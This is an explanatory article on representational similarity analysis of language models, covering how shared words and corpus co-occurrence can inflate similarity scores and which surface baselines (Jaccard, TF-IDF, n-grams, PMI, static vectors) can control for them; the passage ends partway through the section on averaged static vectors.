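# Controlling for lexical and co-occurrence similarity in representational similarity analysis of language models

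## How representational similarity analysis works and how wording enters it

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating the distances each assigns between the same items. Suppose both systems place *cat* near *dog* and far from *essay*. If they agree like this over many pairs, their distances correlate, and the systems organise the items in a similar way. Researchers apply RSA to brain scans, human judgments and language models. One of the two systems can also be a hypothesis, such as that all animal words lie close together, written as a table of distances. RSA then measures how closely a model's internal activity matches the proposed structure of meaning.

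Texts on the same subject tend to share words, or to use words that often appear in the same kind of text. The distances between a language model's representations can therefore match a hypothesis about meaning even if they reflect only vocabulary.

### Origins in neuroscience

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed the method because comparing a computational model of vision directly with a brain scan requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which voxel, the small cube of tissue that a scanner measures. This correspondence is unknown, and the same problem arises between subjects, species and types of scanner. They replaced the activity patterns with a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a symmetric table giving the distance between every pair of items in one representation. They demonstrated the method on scans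 of people's responses to visual objects, relating two regions of visual cortex to models of widely varying complexity.

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, trace the idea behind representational similarity analysis to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman. In 1970, they argued that the mental representation of a square need not be square. It only needs to be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this agreement between the relations among things and the relations among their representations a second-order isomorphism.

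Researchers began applying RSA to language models in the late 2010s. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare four language encoders (GoogleLM, ELMo, BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder) with one another and with brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

### From text to a matrix of distances

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors make up layer 0. A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. In models that process text from left to right, this information comes only from earlier tokens. A token's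 vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it. The models have 28 to 42 layers, and each hidden state has 3,072 to 5,120 numbers.

RSA needs one vector per item, and a sentence has many tokens. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, set out the two usual choices. For a sentence $x$ of $T$ tokens, with $h_\ell(x)_t$ the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, they are

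$$h_\ell^{\text{mean}}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_\ell(x)_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_\ell^{\text{last}}(x)=h_\ell(x)_T .$$

The mean weights every word equally. The last token has a different advantage, because in a left-to-right model it is the only position that can attend to the whole input.

When the items are single words, the researcher also has to choose a context for them. Schiekiera and colleagues extracted hidden states for 5,000 nouns in several ways, including averaging over 50 natural sentences containing the noun and inserting the noun into a fixed question about its meaning. They compared the hidden states with each model's own choices of related words. On average, the match peaked about 30% of the way through the network with the fixed question and about 72% of the way through with averaging. A claim that "meaning emerges at layer 20" can therefore depend on how the researcher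 extracted the vectors.

The next step is to compute a distance between every two items. The usual measure is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

$$D_\ell(i,j)=1-\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Some studies instead scale every vector to length 1 and take the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. As Rizwan and colleagues note, the square of that distance equals twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank the pairs identically. Whether to centre the vectors matters more. Hidden states in transformers tend to lie in a narrow cone, and the direction they share can dominate every cosine. Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the average vector over the vocabulary before comparing vectors.

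These distances make up the RDM. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, say that such a matrix captures which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The diagonal is all zeros because each item's distance from itself is zero, and the lower half repeats the upper. Researchers therefore keep only the upper triangle, which has $n(n-1)/2$ entries for $n$ items. For 5,000 nouns that is about 12.5 million entries, from which Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000.

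### The concept matrix and the second-order correlation

The hypothesis about meaning is expressed as a table of the same shape, called the concept matrix. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, built several. In the simplest, two words have distance 0 if they are the same part of speech and 1 otherwise. For semantic similarity, they used human ratings such as SimLex-999, in which *vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8 out of 10 and *hole* and *agreement* score 0.3. People have rated only a few of the possible word pairs, so this comparison uses only the rated pairs.

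With the model's RDM $D_\ell$ and the concept matrix $C$ in hand, the RSA score is the correlation between their upper triangles:

$$r_\ell=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(D_\ell(i,j)-\bar D_\ell\big)\big(C(i,j)-\bar C\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\big(D_\ell(i,j)-\bar D_\ell\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\big(C(i,j)-\bar C\big)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over all pairs. This is Pearson's correlation. Many studies replace the distances by their ranks, which gives Spearman's correlation, because a hypothesis often predicts only which pairs are closer and not by how much. Papadimitriou and Prince, who use another rank measure (Kendall's), warn against reading much into the absolute size of a score. A high correlation with the part-of-speech matrix would mean that the vectors encoded little besides part of speech. They recommend comparing scores across hypotheses or stages of training.

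This procedure does not require a mapping from one space to the other. A vector of 300 numbers and a vector of 4,096 have no common coordinates, but 100 items yield 4,950 distances in either space, and position $(i,j)$ refers to the same pair of items in both. Rotating a space or reordering its dimensions leaves the distances unchanged. The alternative is to fit a mapping between the spaces, but Cowley and colleagues point out that in high dimensions this can produce apparent structure that is not there.

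Their own experiment on the small model gemma-2-2b-it illustrates that RSA can detect similar structure in two domains even when they share hardly any direction. They built vectors for 18 expressions for states of water, such as *icy water*, and for temperatures in degrees Celsius, after checking that neither set of training texts mentioned the other subject. They took the differences between colder and warmer concepts in each domain, for example from *icy water* to *boiling water* and from 1 °C to 100 °C. Matching differences were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07 at layer 10, but the pattern of distances among the water differences correlated at 0.62 with the pattern among the temperature differences.

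How high a correlation of 0.62 is depends on the correlation expected by chance, which is above zero here. RDM entries that involve the same item are not independent, so Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels of the water expressions, rebuilt the matrix and recomputed the correlation thousands of times. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31, because differences that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever their labels. Permutation tests that shuffle items instead of individual pairs go back to Mantel (1967). They test whether a match could be due to chance, but they don't rule out a systematic alternative explanation.

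### How wording produces a match

RSA measures how closely two systems' similarity matrices agree, so a high score doesn't show which properties of the items produced it. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed this with two artificial systems that transform points in a plane by different functions. Similarity in one depends on the straight-line distance between points, and in the other only on the angle. For points standing for birds and bicycles, the two measures happened to agree, and the systems' matrices correlated strongly. With points standing for dogs and airplanes, the same functions produced a low correlation. They call the spurious agreement a mimic effect. In language, wording is an obvious candidate for this kind of confound, and it can work in two ways.

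Lexical similarity is the degree to which two inputs contain the same words or word sequences. A word that occurs in two sentences contributes the same vector to both at layer 0, which makes their representations more similar before the model has processed anything. Rizwan and colleagues found that this effect persists through all layers of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to embed sentences.

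Co-occurrence similarity is the degree to which words appear together, or near the same other words, in a corpus. Two texts can have it without sharing any words. Linguists of the 1950s, such as Harris and Firth, observed that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which is now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with *ongchoi*. A reader who sees this word near *garlic*, *rice* and *sauteed*, where *spinach* and *chard* also occur, will guess that it is a leafy green. In their Wikipedia counts, *pie* appears near *cherry* 442 times and near *strawberry* 60 times, but only 5 times each near *digital* and *information*, which instead appear near *computer* and *data*. Words can also appear together without being similar in meaning, as *coffee* and *cup* do.

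Static word vectors compress such statistics into one fixed vector per word; word2vec, GloVe and fastText are the best-known methods. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) contrasts them with transformers, which compute a different vector for the same word in each context. But a transformer also starts from static vectors, at layer 0, and these already carry a good deal of meaning. Papadimitriou and Prince studied only these vectors, in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, and found that the vectors' correlation with the SimLex ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 training steps. So a model's vectors can correlate with human judgments of meaning even before the model combines information from different words. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that the later hidden states simply retain much of this information.

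Schiekiera and colleagues left out layer 0 because context has not yet altered its vectors, which therefore tend to reflect a word's identity more than the contextual similarity under study. Even so, fastText distances correlated with distances in the later layers at 0.20 on average. This falls far short of a full explanation, but many concept matrices fit the later layers no better.

### Four sentences

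A small example separates the possibilities.

- A: The dog chased the cat.
- B: The cat chased the dog.
- C: The hound pursued the kitten.
- D: The teacher graded the essay.

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A and B consist of the same four words, so their similarity is 4/4, or 1. A and C share only *the* out of seven distinct words, so their similarity is 1/7. A and D also score 1/7. Word overlap alone therefore makes B the nearest neighbour of A, although B reverses the roles of the two animals. C, the paraphrase, is no closer to A than D is, although D is about marking essays.

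Static word vectors solve half of this problem. Abnar and colleagues represented a sentence by the average of its GloVe vectors, which discards word order. C should move close to A, because *hound*, *pursued* and *kitten* occur in much the same contexts as *dog*, *chased* and *cat*. But A and B have the same average, so their distance is 0. The table shows these distances alongside two concept matrices, one for topic (animals chasing each other) and one for the event (who chases whom).

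| Pair | Word overlap (1 − Jaccard) | Averaged static vectors | Concept: same topic | Concept: same event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A–C | 6/7 | small | 0 | 0 |
| B–C | 6/7 | small | 0 | 1 |
| A–D | 6/7 | large | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 6/7 | large | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | 6/7 | large | 1 | 1 |

Word overlap has a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the topic matrix, even though it misses the paraphrase. Averaged static vectors correlate with that matrix at 0.90 or higher, as long as every "large" distance exceeds the "small" ones. With the event matrix, word overlap correlates at −0.20, but averaged static vectors still correlate at about 0.27, although they contain no information about which animal did the chasing. Six pairs are far too few for a real test, but the example shows that a positive correlation with an event matrix is not by itself evidence that a model represents events.

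An average that ignores word order cannot place A closer to C than to B, because it puts A and B at distance 0. To do that, the model has to use the order of the words. A match between hidden states and a concept matrix may therefore reflect words that the items share, words that occur near the same other words in the corpus, or structure that the model computes from context.

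## How strongly shared words shape hidden-state similarity

Shared words can keep two sentences' vectors close for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a researcher represents a sentence by the mean of its $T$ token vectors, then replaces a few words without changing the number of tokens. If the other tokens' vectors stay the same, the mean moves by

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in R}\big(h'_t-h_t\big),$$

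where $R$ is the set of replaced positions and $h'_t$ is the new vector at position $t$. The longer the sentence, the smaller this movement tends to be, whatever the new words mean. With static word vectors the other tokens never change. In a transformer, attention can spread the effect of a replacement to other tokens, so a sentence that has become nonsense could end up far from the original.

He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, measured how far this arithmetic holds in transformers. They took sentences containing a two-word compound, such as *front man*, and replaced the compound with either a synonym (*representative*) or random words of similar frequency (*battlefront serviceman*). Their natural English sentences averaged 23.4 words, so the original and altered versions shared over 91% of their words. They used sentence length as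 a proxy for overlap and correlated it with the cosine similarity of the two versions. For random replacements, Spearman's correlation was 0.87 for word2vec, 0.82 for BERT, 0.80 for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and 0.62 for LLaMA2 13B. For synonyms, the correlations were 0.71, 0.58, 0.44 and 0.46, respectively.

LLaMA2 is well below word2vec on both counts, so attention probably reduces the dependence on length, as one would hope. But 0.62 is still a strong dependence for sentences that mostly no longer make sense. Length is also an indirect measure, and it can't show what happens when shared words and shared meaning conflict.

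### Triplets that set wording against meaning

Rizwan and colleagues created that conflict with triplets of an anchor, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses the anchor's words but means something else. In one triplet, the anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake," the paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon," and the distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake." The anchor and distractor contain exactly the same words, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. The anchor and paraphrase share 6 of 11 distinct words, which gives a similarity of 0.55.

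A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With $D_\ell$ for distance at layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of triplets, the success rate is

$$\mathrm{SR}_\ell=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in\mathcal T}\mathbf 1\big[D_\ell(a,p)<\min\{D_\ell(a,d),\,D_\ell(p,d)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the three distances fell in random order, a third of the triplets would succeed. Averaged static vectors, which ignore word order, must fail on the cupcake triplet.

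The triplets came from two datasets. CounterFact consists of unfinished factual statements. For the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from", a paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and a distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". Rizwan and colleagues drew 125,000 triplets from 5,000 such anchors. The cupcake example comes from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions that Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) describe in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*. They took pairs of true and false captions and had the language model Mistral 7B write a second true caption in different words, and two experts corrected the results. The false caption replaces an object in 1,652 of the 4,757 triplets, a relation in 1,406 and an attribute such as colour in 788. It swaps two attributes in another 666 and two objects in the remaining 245.

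Rizwan and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Both versions had failures at every depth, but fewer in the later layers. Their success rates were similar until about the middle of the network, after which the instruction-tuned versions improved faster. On SugarCrepe++, failures remained common even in the later layers.

They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Both were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor names a different person or place. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the false caption changed the main object and much worse when it changed only an attribute or a relation. Training for semantic similarity therefore helps most when a single noun distinguishes the texts. It does less to keep shared words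 from distorting a concept matrix about who does what to whom.

The result also depends on pooling, which means either averaging the token vectors or using only the last one. Averaged vectors generally had higher success rates than last-token vectors in the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, with a clear gap on CounterFact and a smaller one on SugarCrepe++. Last-token vectors were more sensitive to the instruction placed before the text. Across four prompt formats for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, the layer-by-layer curves had an average distance correlation (a measure of dependence where 1 is the maximum) of 0.993 for averaged vectors and 0.78 for last-token vectors.

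An earlier, more lenient version of the test compared only two distances, anchor to paraphrase and anchor to distractor, so random ordering would fail half the time. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, found that at layer 2 the distractor was closer to the anchor than the paraphrase was in 46% of CounterFact triplets for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7b and 10% for GPT2-XL. They chose layer 2 because lexical influence was weak there, and the failure rate rose again in the middle layers. Their paraphrases and distractors had the same average word overlap with the anchor, so the number of shared words can't explain these failures by itself. A shared sentence frame, as in "The twin city of Portsmouth is" and "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", may matter as much.

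Some widely used encoders do far worse than chance at matching opinions by stance when shared wording points the other way. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested this with 875 triplets, each pairing a person's opinion with two GPT-4o rewrites, one that kept the vocabulary but reversed the stance and one that kept the stance in different words. The rewrite with the same stance had the higher cosine similarity to the original in 48.3% of cases for sentence-T5-XL, 26.7% for e5-large-v2, 8.2% for all-mpnet-base and 6.3% for BGE-large. On triplets of real opinions, where wording and stance could agree, the same encoders scored 58–60%. The reversed statement also keeps its topic, so these numbers mix the effect of shared words with that of shared subject matter. Even so, modest success on natural text apparently gives little evidence of which property produced it.

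Shared words also affect tools built on hidden states. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing token vectors from a transformer, here DeBERTa-XLarge. For 500 documents, Rizwan and colleagues compared the reference summary with a text that reused the document's words without conveying its topic. BERTScore rated that text at least as highly as the reference summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

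### Word form against word meaning

Sentence triplets can't say how much of the similarity comes from form and how much from meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two for single words. They paired sentences from SemCor, a corpus in which annotators had marked the sense of each word, under four conditions:

- same word, same sense: *bank* as a lender in both sentences;
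- same word, different sense: *bank* as a lender and *bank* as a riverside;
- different word, same sense: *bank* as a lender and a synonym;
- different word, different sense: *bank* and an unrelated word.

The study covered 407 nouns and verbs and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared the activations of neurons in each model's feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately after attention. In all nine models, average similarity across layers was highest for pairs with the same word and sense, followed by the same word in different senses, synonyms, and unrelated words. Sharing a word form thus produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

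To compare layers, they defined a lexical contribution ratio. Writing $S$ for average similarity,

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{S_{\text{same word, different sense}}-S_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{S_{\text{same word, same sense}}-S_{\text{different word, different sense}}}.$$

If a shared word adds a fixed amount $w$ to the similarity and a shared meaning adds $m$, then $R_{\text{lex}}=(w-m)/(w+m)$, so $w/m=(1+R_{\text{lex}})/(1-R_{\text{lex}})$. At a ratio of 0.29, a shared word adds about 1.8 times as much as a shared meaning, and at 0.74 it adds nearly seven times as much. Ait Hou and Hwa found only small departures from this additive pattern.

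| Model | Layer 0 (token embeddings) | First block | Near the middle | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The ratio falls with depth overall, though not steadily, and stays above zero at every layer. In LLaMA-2-13B it drops to 0.26 a quarter of the way through, rises to 0.48 at the middle and then falls again. In ELECTRA it more than doubles between the middle and the end.

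The layer 0 column is a baseline. Its ratio is high because these vectors ignore context, and it is below 1 mainly because synonyms already lie closer together than unrelated words. In the six left-to-right models with a reported baseline, the first block's ratio is 0.015 to 0.096 higher. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude from this that the models don't merely inherit the effect from their embeddings. That holds for the first block of these models, but in BERT and ELECTRA the first block is below the baseline, and in every model the deeper layers are far below it. The later layers could therefore contain a weakened version of what was in the embeddings. This makes layer 0 a sensible control for RSA, though a model can add to the effect in its first block.

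The comparison probably understates the contribution of meaning. Synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing, whereas two occurrences of *bank* have identical forms, and only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in the corpus. The comparison also measures feed-forward neurons, not the hidden states that RSA normally uses. But Ait Hou and Hwa found the same ordering in the attention outputs, and each layer adds both its attention and feed-forward outputs to the hidden state.

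Word form affects similarity more than meaning does, but this depends on a small part of the activations. Removing 50 directions associated with word form from GPT-2's activations (1.6% of the total) made synonyms more similar than uses of the same word in different senses. Removing 50 directions (0.6%) from Pythia-1B's activations had the same effect.

### Depth as a protection

Hidden states can still carry information about the input token in later layers, contrary to the common picture of transformers in which early layers handle words and later layers handle meaning. A researcher therefore can't count on avoiding the confound by choosing a late enough layer. Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to recover the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before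 dropping again near the output.

The middle layers lost word identity without capturing meaning better. Rizwan and colleagues also ran each layer's sentence vectors through MTEB, a standard collection of tasks for text embeddings. Performance on classification, retrieval and semantic similarity dipped or stalled at roughly 40–60% of the network's depth, though performance on clustering and reranking did not dip. The triplet failures were also most frequent at these depths.

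So shared words distorted distances most where a probe was least able to recover the words. This can happen because a probe can use one informative direction even if it accounts for little of the variation between vectors, whereas cosine distance sums over all directions and depends mostly on those where the vectors have large components. Low probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that a layer's RDM is free of lexical influence.

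Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, seem to have found the opposite pattern. In DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), sentences and their paraphrases were least alike in the early layers and most alike in the central ones. The same was true in Gemma 3 12B, one of the models in which Rizwan and colleagues found the central dip. However, the two tests measure different things. Acevedo and colleagues took about 2,000 sentences with a paraphrase of each, and checked whether the paraphrases of nearest-neighbour sentences were also close to each other. They did not include near copies with a different meaning. A central layer can arrange sentences and their paraphrases by topic in much the same way and still be poor at separating a paraphrase from a distractor that shares words with the original.

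They also found evidence that shared sentence structure is a confound, which word counts miss. They paired sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush." When they concatenated the token vectors, similarity exceeded 0.7 at every layer, on a scale where random pairs score 0. When they averaged the vectors, it was lower but still above 0.4. Averaging instead raised the similarity of paraphrases. A researcher interested in topics would therefore do better to average the token vectors, though this loses some information about sentence structure.

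### The case for keeping word identity

This sensitivity to shared words is arguably not a defect, because a language model's task is to predict the next token, which often requires information about the exact word. A text about Pittsburgh will probably mention *Pittsburgh* again, and a model that kept only "a city in Pennsylvania" would predict the name badly. Ait Hou and Hwa partly agree. They think that neurons responding to every sense of a word probably hold a representation from before the model has identified which sense applies.

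In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on 25 models of up to 8 billion parameters. In English, accuracy at identifying a word's base form, such as *walk* for *walked*, started at 0.8–1.0 and declined with depth, though less so in decoder models above 5 billion parameters. Accuracy for inflection, such as past tense or plural, stayed near 0.9–1.0 throughout. Grammatical form thus seems to remain readable across layers, while word identity becomes harder to read out. But probes trained on arbitrary labels for each word did about as well as those trained on base forms, so the high early scores may reflect memorised associations. There are also far more base forms than inflections, which makes base forms harder to identify at every layer.

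The objection is a good defence of the models, but it doesn't solve the problem of interpreting an RSA result, because an RSA score supports a claim about what the distances between hidden states reflect. If word identity is useful for prediction, there is more reason to expect those distances to reflect it.

A related result limits what a corrected score can show. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) compared paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, matching the two groups for word overlap. It measured how well a score separated the groups by AUC, the probability that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair, where 0.5 is chance. When Llama 3 8B processed each sentence separately, the cosine of the last-token vectors reached 0.53. Averaging the token vectors helped little, giving 0.57–0.64 across the models tested. When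 the model processed both sentences in one input, a linear probe on the last token reached 0.90, and replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one brought the AUC back to near chance. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

RSA always compares separately encoded items, so it can miss a relation that a model computes well once both items are in its context. In Llama 3 8B, the signal from encoding items together was strongest at layer 16 of 32, in the region where the triplet test gives its worst results for other Llama models. A weak match there, after correcting for wording, would be evidence about how the vectors are arranged, but much weaker evidence about what the model can work out. The final layer calls for similar caution, because *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found that part of speech accounted for a larger share of the structure in the token scores than in the last hidden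 states from which the model computed them.

### What this means for an RSA score

The triplet tests are deliberately adversarial, and few pairs in most stimulus sets are near copies of one another, so the tests' failure rates don't translate directly into an error in an RSA score. But in ordinary text, passages that share words usually also have similar meanings, so lexical influence raises the score instead of lowering it and is easy to miss.

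If a layer's distances reflect a concept only through shared words, then in a linear model its RSA score equals the correlation between the layer's RDM and the surface (word-overlap) matrix, multiplied by the correlation between the surface and concept matrices. If the surface and concept matrices correlate at 0.5, a layer whose RDM correlates with the surface matrix at 0.6 will score 0.30, and a layer where that correlation is 0.2 will score 0.10, though neither encodes anything else about the concept. A plot of these scores against depth would seem to show the concept emerging or fading, although only the influence of the wording had changed.

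A correction estimated at one layer can't be reused at the next. The word-form ratio in LLaMA-2-13B nearly doubles between a quarter and half of the way through the network, and word overlap affects averaged and last-token vectors differently at the same depth. Researchers therefore need to estimate the surface contribution separately for every layer and pooling method they report. They also need separate estimates when comparing a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, because the two models' sensitivity to shared words is similar in the first half of the network but diverges in the second.

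## Surface baselines: shared words, n-grams and static word vectors

To estimate how much of an RSA score comes from wording, a researcher needs a surface matrix for the same items, computed from their words or from corpus statistics without running the language model. Surface measures differ in how much meaning they capture. Word overlap captures very little, so a model can outscore it and still reflect only vocabulary. Static word vectors capture a good deal of meaning, which may be why a model agrees with them.

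### Shared words

The simplest surface matrix uses Jaccard similarity. For two texts with word sets $X$ and $Y$, the distance is

$$D_{\text{Jac}}=1-\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}.$$

The result depends on what counts as a word. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) applies the formula to the set of tokens that the model's own tokenizer produces. For "The dog chased the cat" (A) and "The hound pursued the kitten" (C), the similarity is 1/7 when computed over words. But tokenizers usually distinguish *The* from *the* and count the full stop as a token. If every word is a single token, A and C share three of nine distinct tokens, and their similarity is 1/3. Using tokens matches the model's input more closely but is further from what a reader would call shared vocabulary.

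*One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) lists several other problems with using raw Jaccard similarity to measure token overlap between languages: rare tokens count as much as common ones, punctuation inflates the overlap, and texts of unequal size bias it. Unequal size also lowers the score for sentences. If a sentence has five distinct words and all of them appear in a sentence with 20 distinct words, the pair scores only 0.25. Researchers comparing whole languages can draw samples of equal size. Single sentences are too short for that, so researchers have to match their lengths in advance or add a matrix of length differences as a second control.

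Jaccard similarity also ignores repetition. *Perturbation* (2026) uses a variant that divides the number of shared word occurrences by the length of the longer text. A and C both contain *the* twice among five words, so they score 2/5. The study applied this measure to the words a model had to produce in different test conditions. One control condition shared none of these words with some of the test conditions, which made it too easy to beat. If the items are prompts with expected answers, the overlap between the answers is also worth checking.

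TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. The weight of word $w$ in text $x$ is

$$\text{tf}(w,x)\cdot\log\frac{N}{n_w},$$

where $\text{tf}(w,x)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $x$, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of their lists of weights. With raw counts, A and C have a cosine of 4/7, or 0.57, entirely because of *the*. If the four example sentences are the whole collection, *the* occurs in all of them and has weight 0, so the TF-IDF cosine is 0.

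In small collections, this weighting is sensitive to the exact formula. *Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations* (2018) uses $\log\frac{N}{1+n_w}$, which avoids dividing by zero for unseen words. Over four sentences, this formula gives *the* a negative weight and raises the cosine of A and C to 0.23. Over thousands of sentences, the two formulas give nearly the same weights. The document counts should therefore come from a large collection. Every comparison should also use the same vocabulary.

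Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used one vocabulary of 6,481 terms to compare replies from 16 Llama and Gemma models with the preceding turn of a human dialogue. Measured by sentence embeddings, the instruction-tuned model's replies were closer to the preceding turn than the pretrained model's in all eight model pairs. The TF-IDF results were more mixed. A difference in embedding similarity therefore need not appear in TF-IDF similarity, and a TF-IDF control would leave much of it in place.

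Lexical measures can also connect texts that share no words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) ranks a model's training documents by their lexical similarity to each text, using Jaccard, TF-IDF or BM25 (a search formula that limits the effect of repeated words and adjusts for length). Two texts are then similar if they resemble the same training documents, which is already a form of co-occurrence similarity. For example, "The hound pursued the kitten" could be close to "The dog chased the cat" if the training data contained enough stories about hounds, dogs, kittens and cats.

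### Word order and spelling

None of these measures uses word order. The usual remedy is to count n-grams (sequences of $n$ adjacent words) instead of single words.

"The dog chased the cat" contains the bigrams *the dog*, *dog chased*, *chased the* and *the cat*. "The cat chased the dog" contains *the cat*, *cat chased*, *chased the* and *the dog*. The sentences share three of five distinct bigrams, so their similarity falls from 1 with single words to 0.6 with bigrams. It falls to 0 with trigrams, because they have no three-word sequence in common. Longer n-grams capture more of the word order, but they soon leave almost every pair of sentences with no overlap. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) measured the overlap between its training and test prompts with both single words and bigrams, which is a reasonable precaution here too.

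Bigrams distinguish A from B, but they don't bring the paraphrase C closer to A. They reflect the change in word order but don't encode who is chasing whom.

Character n-grams measure overlap in spelling. *Chased* and *chasing* share two of their seven distinct three-letter sequences. If the end of a word counts as a character, *chased*, *pursued* and *graded* all share the sequence *ed* plus word end. A character-based matrix therefore picks up some grammatical form, such as the past tense. This helps a researcher who wants to control for inflection, but controlling for the matrix removes part of the signal if the concept under study is grammatical.

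### Co-occurrence counts

A co-occurrence matrix starts with a table of how often each word appears near each other word in a corpus. Raw counts mostly reflect frequency, since nearly every word appears near *the*. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency expected if the two words were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)},\qquad \text{PPMI}(w,c)=\max\big(0,\text{PMI}(w,c)\big).$$

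Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs of nearby words, with *hound* first in 100 of them and *barked* second in 500. If the two words occurred independently, we would expect 0.05 pairs of *hound* and *barked*. If there are 10, their PMI is $\log 200$, or 5.3 with natural logarithms. The positive version, PPMI, replaces negative values with zero, since a corpus rarely has enough data to establish that two words occur together less often than chance.

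Pointwise mutual information (PMI) overstates the association between rare words. In a sample of 1,000,000 word pairs, two words that each occur only once, in the same pair, have a PMI of $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8. Researchers therefore usually set a minimum frequency.

There are two ways to turn the table into a surface matrix. One uses the PMI of each word pair, which makes *coffee* close to *cup*. The other uses the cosine between the two words' rows of PPMI values, which makes *coffee* close to *tea* because they appear near the same words. A concept matrix based on categories is likely to correlate more with the cosine matrix, and one based on scenes or topics may correlate strongly with the PMI matrix. A window of one or two words tends to group words with the same grammatical role, while a wider window tends to group words from the same topic.

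### Averaged static vectors

GloVe learns from a co-occurrence table for the whole corpus, whereas fastText builds each word's vector from its character n-grams (*Evolution of Semantic Similarity*, 2020). FastText may therefore place *chased* near *chasing* partly because of their spelling. A fastText control combines lexical and co-occurrence similarity, so if it overlaps with the model, the researcher can't tell which kind of similarity is responsible.

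For a text, the usual baseline is a weighted average of its word vectors:

$$\bar v(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha(w_t)\,v(w_t).$$

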